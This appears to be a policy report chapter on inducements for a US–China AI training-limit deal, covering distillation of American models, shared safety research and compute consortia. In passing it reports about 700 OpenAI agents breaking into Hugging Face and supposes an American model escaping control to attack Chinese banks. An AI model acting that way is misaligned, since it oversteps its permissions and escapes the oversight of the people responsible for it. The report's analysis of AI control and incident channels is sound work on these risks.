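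In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026). In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made a broader accusation against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), often through resellers that concealed the customer's identity. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it made development much faster and cheaper.

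Some details of this accusation are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 had been available outside the United States for only about 18 days when Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Either a few weeks of Fable 5's answers can noticeably improve a nearly finished model, or Fable 5 contributed less than the agencies suggest.

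It is also unclear how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has a motive, since the official's view helps justify American restrictions and the other view gives Chinese engineers more credit.

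China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that American developers do build on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its Inkling model.

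The ministry is right that the practice is common, but the two cases differ in whether the developer gave permission. Thinking Machines could legally learn from Kimi, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Distillation is not illegal in itself. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. An access agreement would therefore have to define which uses it allowed.

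### How much capability the answers carry

Distillation appears to transfer much of a model's capability, but not all of it. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models distilled from it. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad set of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

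In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a very small open-weight model learned from the outputs of three American models. Its accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose to between 52% and 55% when it learned from their written-out reasoning, but reached only 3% when it learned from questions and final answers alone. On a harder set, its accuracy rose to between 12% and 16% with the reasoning, compared with 11% with final answers alone. A supplier could make copying less effective by hiding the reasoning, although even summaries of it helped the small model somewhat.

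Test scores may exaggerate what a distilled model can do. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that imitation works badly on long tasks, because a model may copy good answers without learning to recover when something goes wrong. A White House memorandum in April 2026 similarly said that distilled models only seem comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

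Even a partial transfer of capabilities through distillation could undermine an agreement that limits training compute. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would otherwise need four times as much. Hosted access would then weaken the limit that China had accepted in exchange for that access. In the bargaining models, a benefit that makes building easier also increases the inducement needed.

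A cap on use would not prevent copying. Epoch AI notes that around 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. A million users would together receive that many if each received 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. The supplier would instead have to recognise copying from the pattern of requests.

The three American agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. That would be a poor rule for an official bargain, because a Chinese hospital could not rely on a model that might be giving it deliberately worse answers. Openly suspending the account and letting the user appeal would be better. Lawful access might also make Chinese companies more careful. Those that now use American models through resellers risk little more than an account, but a licensed user could lose a service its business relies on.

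A supplier cannot take back model outputs, just as it could not take back the nuclear training that India and Iran received. The outputs can also serve military purposes. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that researchers linked to China's armed forces and defence industry have studied distillation (training one model on another's outputs), including ways to avoid detection. It finds that Chinese organisations use, or propose to use, distilled models for surveillance and for military and cyber operations.

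But knowledge from AI models becomes outdated much faster than nuclear know-how. A chemist who learned to separate plutonium in the 1950s could still use that skill in the 1970s, while answers from a 2024 model do little to help a developer reach the frontier in 2026. A developer that relies on distillation therefore needs a regular supply of new answers, and ending its access should slow it more than ending training courses slowed India.

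### Who may use American models now

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies elsewhere that are more than half-owned by Chinese firms. In a statement on distillation, China's Commerce Ministry complained about such broad regional limits (Qianlong, *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控*, 2026), which suggests Beijing would put some value on lawful access. But resellers already get around the limits, so a formal offer would be worth more if enforcement were stricter.

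The US government has restricted its allies' access too. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreigner, even one living in the United States. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with stricter safeguards.

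The episode confirms that a supplier can end hosted access within days. It also shows that a badly prepared cut-off hurts the supplier's own companies, which makes the threat less credible. An access deal with China would need separate accounts, and perhaps separate computers, so that Washington could cut off China alone.

Some of the most capable models never go on general sale. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to approved American institutions, until a second government letter on 26 June allowed certain trusted partners to use it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have given the US government the right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. Developers also give some governments early access for safety testing. The British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024.

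These withheld models would be the most attractive offer to China, because they probably outperform Chinese models by more than public comparisons show. They are also the models the US government is least willing to share.

The United States has tried several export schemes for allies. A rule issued in January 2025 gave 18 close allies preferential treatment and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. It also placed the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. In July, the administration ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications.

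The export packages are partly meant to keep other countries from choosing Chinese technology. Offering China guaranteed access would not defeat that aim, but it could annoy the allies that lost access without warning in June 2026. They would want guarantees at least as good as those offered to a rival.

### Sharing defensive results

A supplier can also use its models to find dangers and share only the findings. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Britain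 could therefore prepare its defences without receiving the models.

As an inducement, such briefings have the advantage that the recipient can check the finding itself but learns little that would help it train a rival model. Regular warnings would also be a continuing benefit that the supplier could stop. China would gain from hearing about a serious flaw early because it has banks, hospitals and power grids to protect.

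But a warning about a flaw can help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the Chinese model GLM 5.3 developed working attacks on the Firefox browser from the published security fixes alone, before users had received the update. If Washington warned Beijing of a flaw before American networks were patched, Chinese intelligence agencies could exploit it. If Washington waited until the fix was public, the warning would no longer be a special benefit.

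Simultaneous warnings might work for flaws that both countries could fix quickly. Agreeing on them would be much harder for cryptography, because replacing it can take years and each country's spies would like to read the other's messages. Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners, so the briefing it received is little guide to whether Washington would trust China with the same information.

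### Whether dependence would last

Supporters of hosted access can argue that it becomes a stronger inducement the more it is used. Companies build software around a particular model, train their staff to use it and stop maintaining alternatives. When Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. If Chinese factories and hospitals risked the same disruption, Beijing would have a stronger reason to keep an agreement.

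Woodward and Rogoyski give a reason to doubt that Beijing would let this happen. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The possibility of being cut off was enough to make China build its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, Russia revive GLONASS, and even America's European allies build Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

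The example also shows that independence can take a long time. BeiDou did not offer worldwide coverage until 2020, and Chinese users relied on GPS in the meantime. A supplier might therefore gain many years of influence, even over a state determined to escape it. In AI, however, most Chinese users could already switch to Chinese models that are some months behind if Washington ended access. That would be inconvenient, but it would give China little reason to give up a frontier programme.

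Beijing could also make sure that China can easily switch away from American models. It might let scientists and private companies use them while requiring banks, power companies and government offices to use Chinese ones. This would resemble its policy on chips. China would then get much of the benefit of access while giving the United States little influence in return.

China's AI developers may depend more on American models than its ordinary users do. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs. If the US official is right that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, an effective ban on it would widen the gap again, and lawful access would be very valuable to China. But the offer would also be most dangerous then, because its value would come from helping China build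 the frontier models that the agreement was supposed to limit.

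## What technical exchange between rivals shows about joint safety research

Joint safety research aims to prevent accidents and misuse, so it seems less likely than access to American models to help China build better models of its own. It covers alignment (training models to do what people intend), control (containing models that do not) and testing for dangerous abilities.

### Why a capable state might want it

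An accident with a powerful model in one country could harm the other. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, give an example from July 2026, when about 700 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably worries less about its own companies than about an American company rushing out a model. A rogue model that caused chaos across China could also threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. China therefore has an interest in how carefully American companies work, even if Chinese companies learn nothing from them.

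Safety research also becomes more valuable as more people use it. Each Chinese developer that adopts a good method makes Americans a little safer too, so the supplier has no reason to ration it. Safety methods are an unusually good benefit to offer a capable state, because a state needs them more as its models improve. Their value to China should grow as Chinese models catch up, while the value of hosted access falls.

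### What the supplier could take away

Published safety research cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement, since a state that leaves can still read it. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on alignment and control, and suggests that the United States might do so even if China did not.

The United States would also find it hard to carry out a threat to stop helping China. If China left the agreement and trained larger models, the United States would have more reason to want those models tested and contained. Ending the help would increase the danger to Americans, so China might not believe the threat.

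Other kinds of safety cooperation are easier to make conditional.

| Form of cooperation | What the supplier could withhold from a state that left | What the supplier risks by sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Nothing | Rivals may use it to improve their products |
| Shared testing methods | New versions, but not what the other side has already learned | Some tests show how to bring out a dangerous ability |
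| Incident warnings | Future warnings | A warning may reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it |
| Joint work on unreleased models | All further access, at once | The rival sees what the newest models can do |

Shared testing methods fall between a one-time benefit, which a state keeps if it leaves the agreement, and a continuing benefit, which it loses. A test for whether a model can help design a pathogen goes out of date as models improve, so a state that left would slowly fall behind. But a state with many good researchers, such as China, could write its own new tests.

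The supplier would often want to send warnings even to a state that had left the agreement. If an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese banks, Washington would have good reason to tell Beijing at once, even if China had stopped observing the training limits. Beijing might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

Joint work on unreleased models would be the most useful inducement, because the supplier could end it immediately and, while it lasted, Chinese researchers would see how fast American AI was improving. That would give Beijing some of the early warning it would need to trust a supplier that might pull far ahead. But it is the inducement American companies and officials are least willing to offer. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes Project Glasswing, in which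 Anthropic lets about 150 organisations in 15 countries use its Mythos model to strengthen their computer systems. None of the organisations is Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American engineers developed them around 1960, and President Kennedy ordered them for weapons stationed in Europe in 1962. Locks on Soviet weapons would also protect Americans by making it harder for a rogue officer to start a war.

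In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to explain why this was possible. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

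Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares American dealings with several nuclear states and argues that the complexity of a safety technology affects whether rivals can share it. One side can describe a simple device to the other in a speech or a short paper. For a complicated one, engineers from both sides have to work together, because they cannot put everything they know in writing, and they have to avoid revealing secrets while they work. This requires trust between the two sides' scientists, which takes years to build.

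The United States did not share the locks with China or Pakistan. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a RAND commentary, says circumstances tended to favour sharing in both cases, but a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered it. By then the locks were also more sophisticated and built deep into the weapon, so explaining them would have revealed more. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began a formal exchange in the mid-1990s, but it ended within a few years amid accusations in Congress of Chinese nuclear espionage.

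In Pakistan's case, RAND reports that American policymakers also feared better control over launches would encourage the country to keep its weapons at higher readiness. A general who worries about theft or an unauthorised launch may store warheads apart from missiles, but with reliable locks might feel able to keep them together. That could raise the overall risk of nuclear war even though each weapon would be safer. The NPT's ban on helping other countries make nuclear weapons was also a legal difficulty with Pakistan, but not with China. The United States instead paid for fences, training and other protection at Pakistani nuclear sites. Pakistani officials had doubts too, because an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

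These cases are better evidence about whether rivals can share safety technology than about whether sharing it secures restraint. The United States shared the designs because it benefited from Soviet weapons being locked. It did not require the Soviet Union to cut its arsenal in return, and it could not have taken the designs back. The refusals came from worries about secrecy, the law and readiness, not from a failure to agree on what to exchange.

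### Which safety topics give the least away

Bucknall and colleagues ask the same question about AI safety research, one topic at a time. They consider four risks of working with a rival:

- The research might advance the most capable AI everywhere, including dangerous abilities.
- It might help the rival more than it helps the leading state.
- It might reveal other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
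- It might give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They apply these criteria to four areas. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for when a developer should report an accident. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much compute a company used in a training run. Evaluations test what a model can do, and infrastructure is the software and computers that safety researchers use.

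| Area, as rated by Bucknall and colleagues | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

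Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Two governments could agree on a definition of an AI incident without discussing how anyone trains a model. The main danger is political, since countries and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

Joint work on verification is a little riskier. Designing a device that records how a chip is used may require knowing a lot about the chip, and inspectors in a data centre might learn how its owner protects it. A rival could also build a hidden flaw into the verification tools that later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed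 resolution. Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement could likewise use tools that record only the answer to one agreed question.

Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A test for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks may also require expert knowledge that governments keep secret. Testing whether a model tends to produce false or biased content depends much less on improving its performance or on secret knowledge.

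The risk of sharing varies most for infrastructure. Software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, reveals little, but a shared cluster of chips can be used to train almost any AI model.

The ratings are expert judgements of the risks of cooperation, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits. Their four areas also leave out some of the hardest cases, including alignment training methods, which change how the model itself behaves. A government should therefore not conclude from the table that safety research as a whole carries only moderate risk.

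This ranking is a problem for a bargain, because the topics that a capable state would miss if it left the agreement are the most dangerous to share. Protocols are the safest topic, but the state would give up almost nothing by leaving, because it already knew most of what they contained.

Verification is the exception. Joint work on it is not much of a reward, but limits on training need verification, and neither side would trust tools that the other had built alone. The superpowers worked together on verification in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Their governments had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited the size of underground tests, but they disagreed about how to check it. The treaty entered into force in 1990. The experiment helped both countries rely on a limit they already wanted, rather than rewarding the Soviet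 Union for accepting one.

### When a safety method improves the product

RAND gives three ways in which American safety research could strengthen Chinese AI. Some safety methods can do this directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that score higher. This can make a model more polite, more useful or more loyal to the Communist Party, depending on who rates the answers.

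Developers can also use some safety tools to make models more capable. For example, a developer can train a model to score higher on a test of cyberattack skill. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of models to find out why they behave as they do, and in a few cases their findings have unexpectedly inspired more efficient designs. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips.

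RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of this by themselves, but argues that even a lead of months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That argument has become more important since January 2025. If the best Chinese models trail American ones by three to ten months, a method that saved Chinese companies two months would close between a fifth and two-thirds of the gap.

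Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure either number with any confidence, but this rough test is useful because it allows exchange on techniques with some military or commercial value, which a ban on sharing anything dual-use would not.

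The test leaves out the objection that American officials raised about Pakistan. RAND applies that objection to AI, warning that more trustworthy models might be used in weapons, power grids and other places where a failure would be disastrous. Suppose "25% safer" means that each use of a model is 25% less likely to cause an accident. The expected number of accidents still rises if the improvement leads people to use the model more than a third more often, because 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. If use doubled, the expected number of accidents would rise by 50%.

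However, only the extra use that the method causes should count. Chinese companies and the Chinese army are adopting AI quickly without American help, and safer models would reduce accidents wherever they would have used AI anyway. The objection is therefore strongest for uses that Beijing now avoids because it considers AI too unreliable, such as letting a model choose targets, and weak for ordinary business software.

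RAND concludes that it is safer to discuss non-technical topics, such as how to manage risks and report incidents. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations that existed in early 2025 required some form of it. Sheehan would also include approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control. If the details proved too sensitive, the two sides could discuss their general approach instead. RAND and Sheehan disagree mostly about how much detail to share, and RAND's caution seems right for tests of abilities related to biological or cyber weapons.

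### The case for exchange without a bargain

The people who make the strongest case for exchange with China do not want to use it as an inducement. Sheehan calls the approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would improve its own safeguards because it thought them necessary, whatever the other did. The two would also share some methods and learn how seriously the other took each risk. American officials could not rely on a Chinese promise alone to test for a risk, but a long technical conversation would show them whether their counterparts had thought hard about it, and that might calm fears of a reckless race.

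Sheehan would reject an offer from China to do more on AI safety in exchange for looser export controls, because making AI safe is difficult work that changes as the models do, and a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, also reject a quid pro quo. They would keep both export controls and access to American models off the agenda, and they do not want the talks to aim at a binding treaty.

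One cited example is the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither made his commitment conditional on the other's. Each government already favoured the policy, and they negotiated only over when and how to announce it. The statement is therefore a good example of coordination, but neither side gave up anything it wanted to keep.

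Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, goes further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as hoping for agreements that would "place some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on American AI. He also wants to keep export controls out of the talks, so China would accept limits in return for American limits rather than for technology or research.

Sheehan's objection applies better to promises to test models than to promises to limit compute. A company that tests its models reluctantly may miss the dangers it is supposed to find, so a supplier can't secure good testing by offering benefits. But a company that stays below a compute limit has complied even if it resents the limit, and inspectors can check how much compute it used. An agreement could therefore reasonably make benefits conditional on training limits, while letting the exchange of safety methods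 go ahead without conditions.

Keeping the scientific exchange separate from negotiations over chips would also protect the exchange. If scientists could meet only when there was progress on chips, a dispute about chips would end contact just when an accident was most likely to cause confusion. But an unconditional exchange does little to keep China in an agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing have set up

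No current exchange between the United States and China requires either country to accept limits on its AI. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has promised to train smaller models or release fewer of them.

Official talks between the United States and China began badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

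Before the September talks, China's state television published a post that many readers took to set out Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the broadcaster asked the United States to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and to show that any rules also bound American companies. It also mentioned joint testing, and possibly regulation, of AI abilities that could cause serious harm. This came closer to discussing limits than the reported American proposal that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information about cyberattacks.

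US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI discussions took place during consultations on economic and trade issues. They were therefore less separate from ordinary bargaining than Carnegie and Brookings had wanted.

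Later that week Xi visited Washington, and both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official statements, which are nearly identical. Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The announcement from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), mentions no restrictions on either side. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

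The channel still lacked basic details two months later. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. On 12 November the governments were still developing the channel and planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

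Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but did not describe any. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

A warning channel could still prevent a crisis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires only that both sides recognise their shared vulnerabilities, not that they already trust each other. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help officials quickly find out what had happened. But earlier hotlines have a poor record. For example, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The new channel also has no announced role for AI companies,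 which would usually be the first to know of an accident.

Scientists have kept up more regular contact than governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign source of co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most such papers have no foreign author. Western and Chinese scientists also meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where participants at one meeting recommended joint work on verification. The United States and China both took part in the international scientific report on AI safety that Britain organised in 2024, but China was not among the first members of the network that government AI safety institutes formed later that year.

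Some of these contacts began in nuclear security. NTI describes an unofficial American–Chinese dialogue on the subject that has met several times since 2018. At its July 2026 meeting in Beijing, participants discussed how AI could help protect nuclear material, including by making security tests more realistic. Such meetings build personal ties. These ties were missing when China wanted nuclear locks, and engineers from the two countries would need them before they could work together on anything as complicated as an unreleased AI model.

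## What existing consortia and AI designs show about shared compute

In a compute consortium, rival states would share machines as well as research. Of the three inducements, only this one could give China the good chips it most lacks. Nobody has built such a facility for frontier AI with rivals as members, so the evidence comes from written proposals, older consortia for satellites and uranium, and China's response when the United States offered it better chips.

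### Three ways to share a cluster

A cluster is a large group of chips that work together on one task, such as training a model. States could share a cluster in three main ways.

| | Rented time | Jointly owned facility | Joint project that alone may train the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the chips sit? | In the supplier's country or a third country | On one member's territory, or spread among several | In most plans, largely in the United States |
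| Who holds the weights? | The renter, once it downloads the model | The member that trained the model | The project, which may also license them to members |
| Who votes? | Nobody, since a contract sets the terms | The owners, usually according to their stakes | Member governments, with special majorities for major decisions |
| What does a departing member lose? | Future computing time | Its time on the cluster, and perhaps its investment | Access to the best models, after giving up its own frontier training |

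Chinese companies already rent compute abroad. Bresnick (2026) reports in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that ByteDance and Alibaba train language models on advanced American chips in third-country data centres. They accept no limits on training in return, so to use rented compute as an inducement, Washington would have to offer much more of it or first close the existing route. *Back to the Future*, a note on chip controls by the research firm Rhodium Group, mentions a bill in Congress that would extend the controls to chips that foreigners use remotely.

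Renting out a cluster gives the supplier some control, because it can see how much compute a customer uses and can stop a run that exceeds an agreed limit. But the customer keeps the weights of every AI model it finishes training. In the bargaining models' terms, the computing time is a continuing payment and each finished AI model is a lump sum.

The United States has so far offered compute to countries other than China. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report from a Washington think tank, recommends giving partners enough compute for less advanced work while the United States and its closest allies keep frontier training for themselves. China would get no compute under this plan. Egan also discusses a deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

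A jointly owned facility makes more sense when one machine costs more than a single member can afford. European countries founded the physics laboratory CERN partly because particle accelerators had become too expensive for national budgets. The third design adds a rule that nobody may train the strongest models anywhere else. This design would be the hardest to leave, because a departing state would have to rebuild a programme it had closed. For the same reason, joining would be riskiest for a state that can already train such models.

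### Belfield's plan for an allied project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. It would develop in five phases:

1. **Agreement on a pilot.** Governments settle the funding, the private partners and the site, and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips in advance.
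2. **Pilot.** The partnership builds a cluster and trains a frontier model. Members use the model through a central service, or licensed companies and agencies in each country receive the weights.
3. **Gradual growth.** If the pilot succeeds, members decide on each larger cluster separately, roughly every one to two years.
4. **Folding in other projects.** Chipmakers sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, so most of the largest training runs take place there.
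5. **Agreements with adversaries.** The partnership becomes the main site for monitoring and verification of the kind used in arms control.

The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. The arrangement is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States gets first access.

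In the last phase, China would stay outside the partnership but receive evidence about what the partnership was doing, such as edited risk assessments. It might also learn when a training run would start and how much compute the run would use. Belfield considers a joint American–Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of espionage and theft would be too high. Belfield also argues that frontier AI has far more military importance than CERN or the International Space Station, where rivals do work together.

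That evidence would have some value to Beijing. Allies and companies would know about each large run, so an American president would find it harder to prepare a surprise. But China would still be outside the project and short of chips. Belfield writes that the plan would "continue and deepen" a situation in which export controls keep China from the frontier.

The fourth phase also depends on those controls. The partnership would buy up the chips that rival projects needed, rather than ban the projects. This could work against an American company that buys from Nvidia, but not against a Chinese company that buys from Huawei. By the plan's fifth phase, China might have a frontier programme that the partnership could not absorb.

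Belfield compares the licensed transfer of weights to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched fuel to power stations under inspection. The comparison is too favourable to sharing weights, because weights do not run out the way a power station's fuel does. Inspectors would therefore have to detect a single copy, which is much harder than accounting for tonnes of uranium.

### Joint laboratories with a training limit

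Other proposals limit training but exempt one laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of them as groundwork for its own treaty proposal.

| Proposal | Who may train above the first limit | Absolute ban |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL) | Only the laboratory, above 10²³ FLOP | Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) | Only the consortium, above 10²⁴ FLOP | None in the version reviewed |
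| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Only a joint laboratory, above a "tolerable" level of risk | Above an "unacceptable" level, until adequate safeguards exist |

DeepSeek's V3 model would have exceeded both numerical limits, so only the joint laboratory could have trained it. China would have to close programmes it has had for years. American companies would have to close theirs too, which might be the main attraction for Beijing.

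The laboratory itself might offer China fairly little. Belfield puts the 2022 training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the JAISL could use only a quarter more compute than that before reaching the absolute ban. Better methods would let it train a stronger model than GPT-4 with the same compute, but Chinese companies could offer their users something similar by continuing to run the models they already have. A laboratory without a compute limit could offer more, but members would then have to trust whoever controlled it.

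### Votes and ownership on the Intelsat model

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has two proposals that are mainly about control. Both draw on Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first global communications satellite system.

The United States had the technology to build the Intelsat satellite system alone. It chose a shared system largely to gain influence in developing countries and to score a victory over the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements with the United States in 1964. Members invested in the system and paid for the capacity they used. In return, they received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to all the technical information.

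Members received votes according to their expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. Its share could fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% of the votes on top of the US share, so the United States needed support from at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, which was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch or a contract but could not block it permanently.

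They accepted these terms because the agreements were temporary. Everyone expected America's technical lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position in the next round. It did, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped America's share of the vote at 40%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, and members would stop frontier training outside the project. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as an ordinary member, and the proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that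 easier.

Ownership would determine votes:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep the rules | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies, which would not vote | 23% |

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but major ones, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

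China would have very little power under these numbers. Even if it bought the entire 23% open to later buyers, and added its part of the 10% set aside for all countries, it would have about 24% of the votes, well short of the third needed to block a major decision. The founders together would have 67%, just over two-thirds, so if they agreed, they could release a model, or refuse to, whatever China thought.

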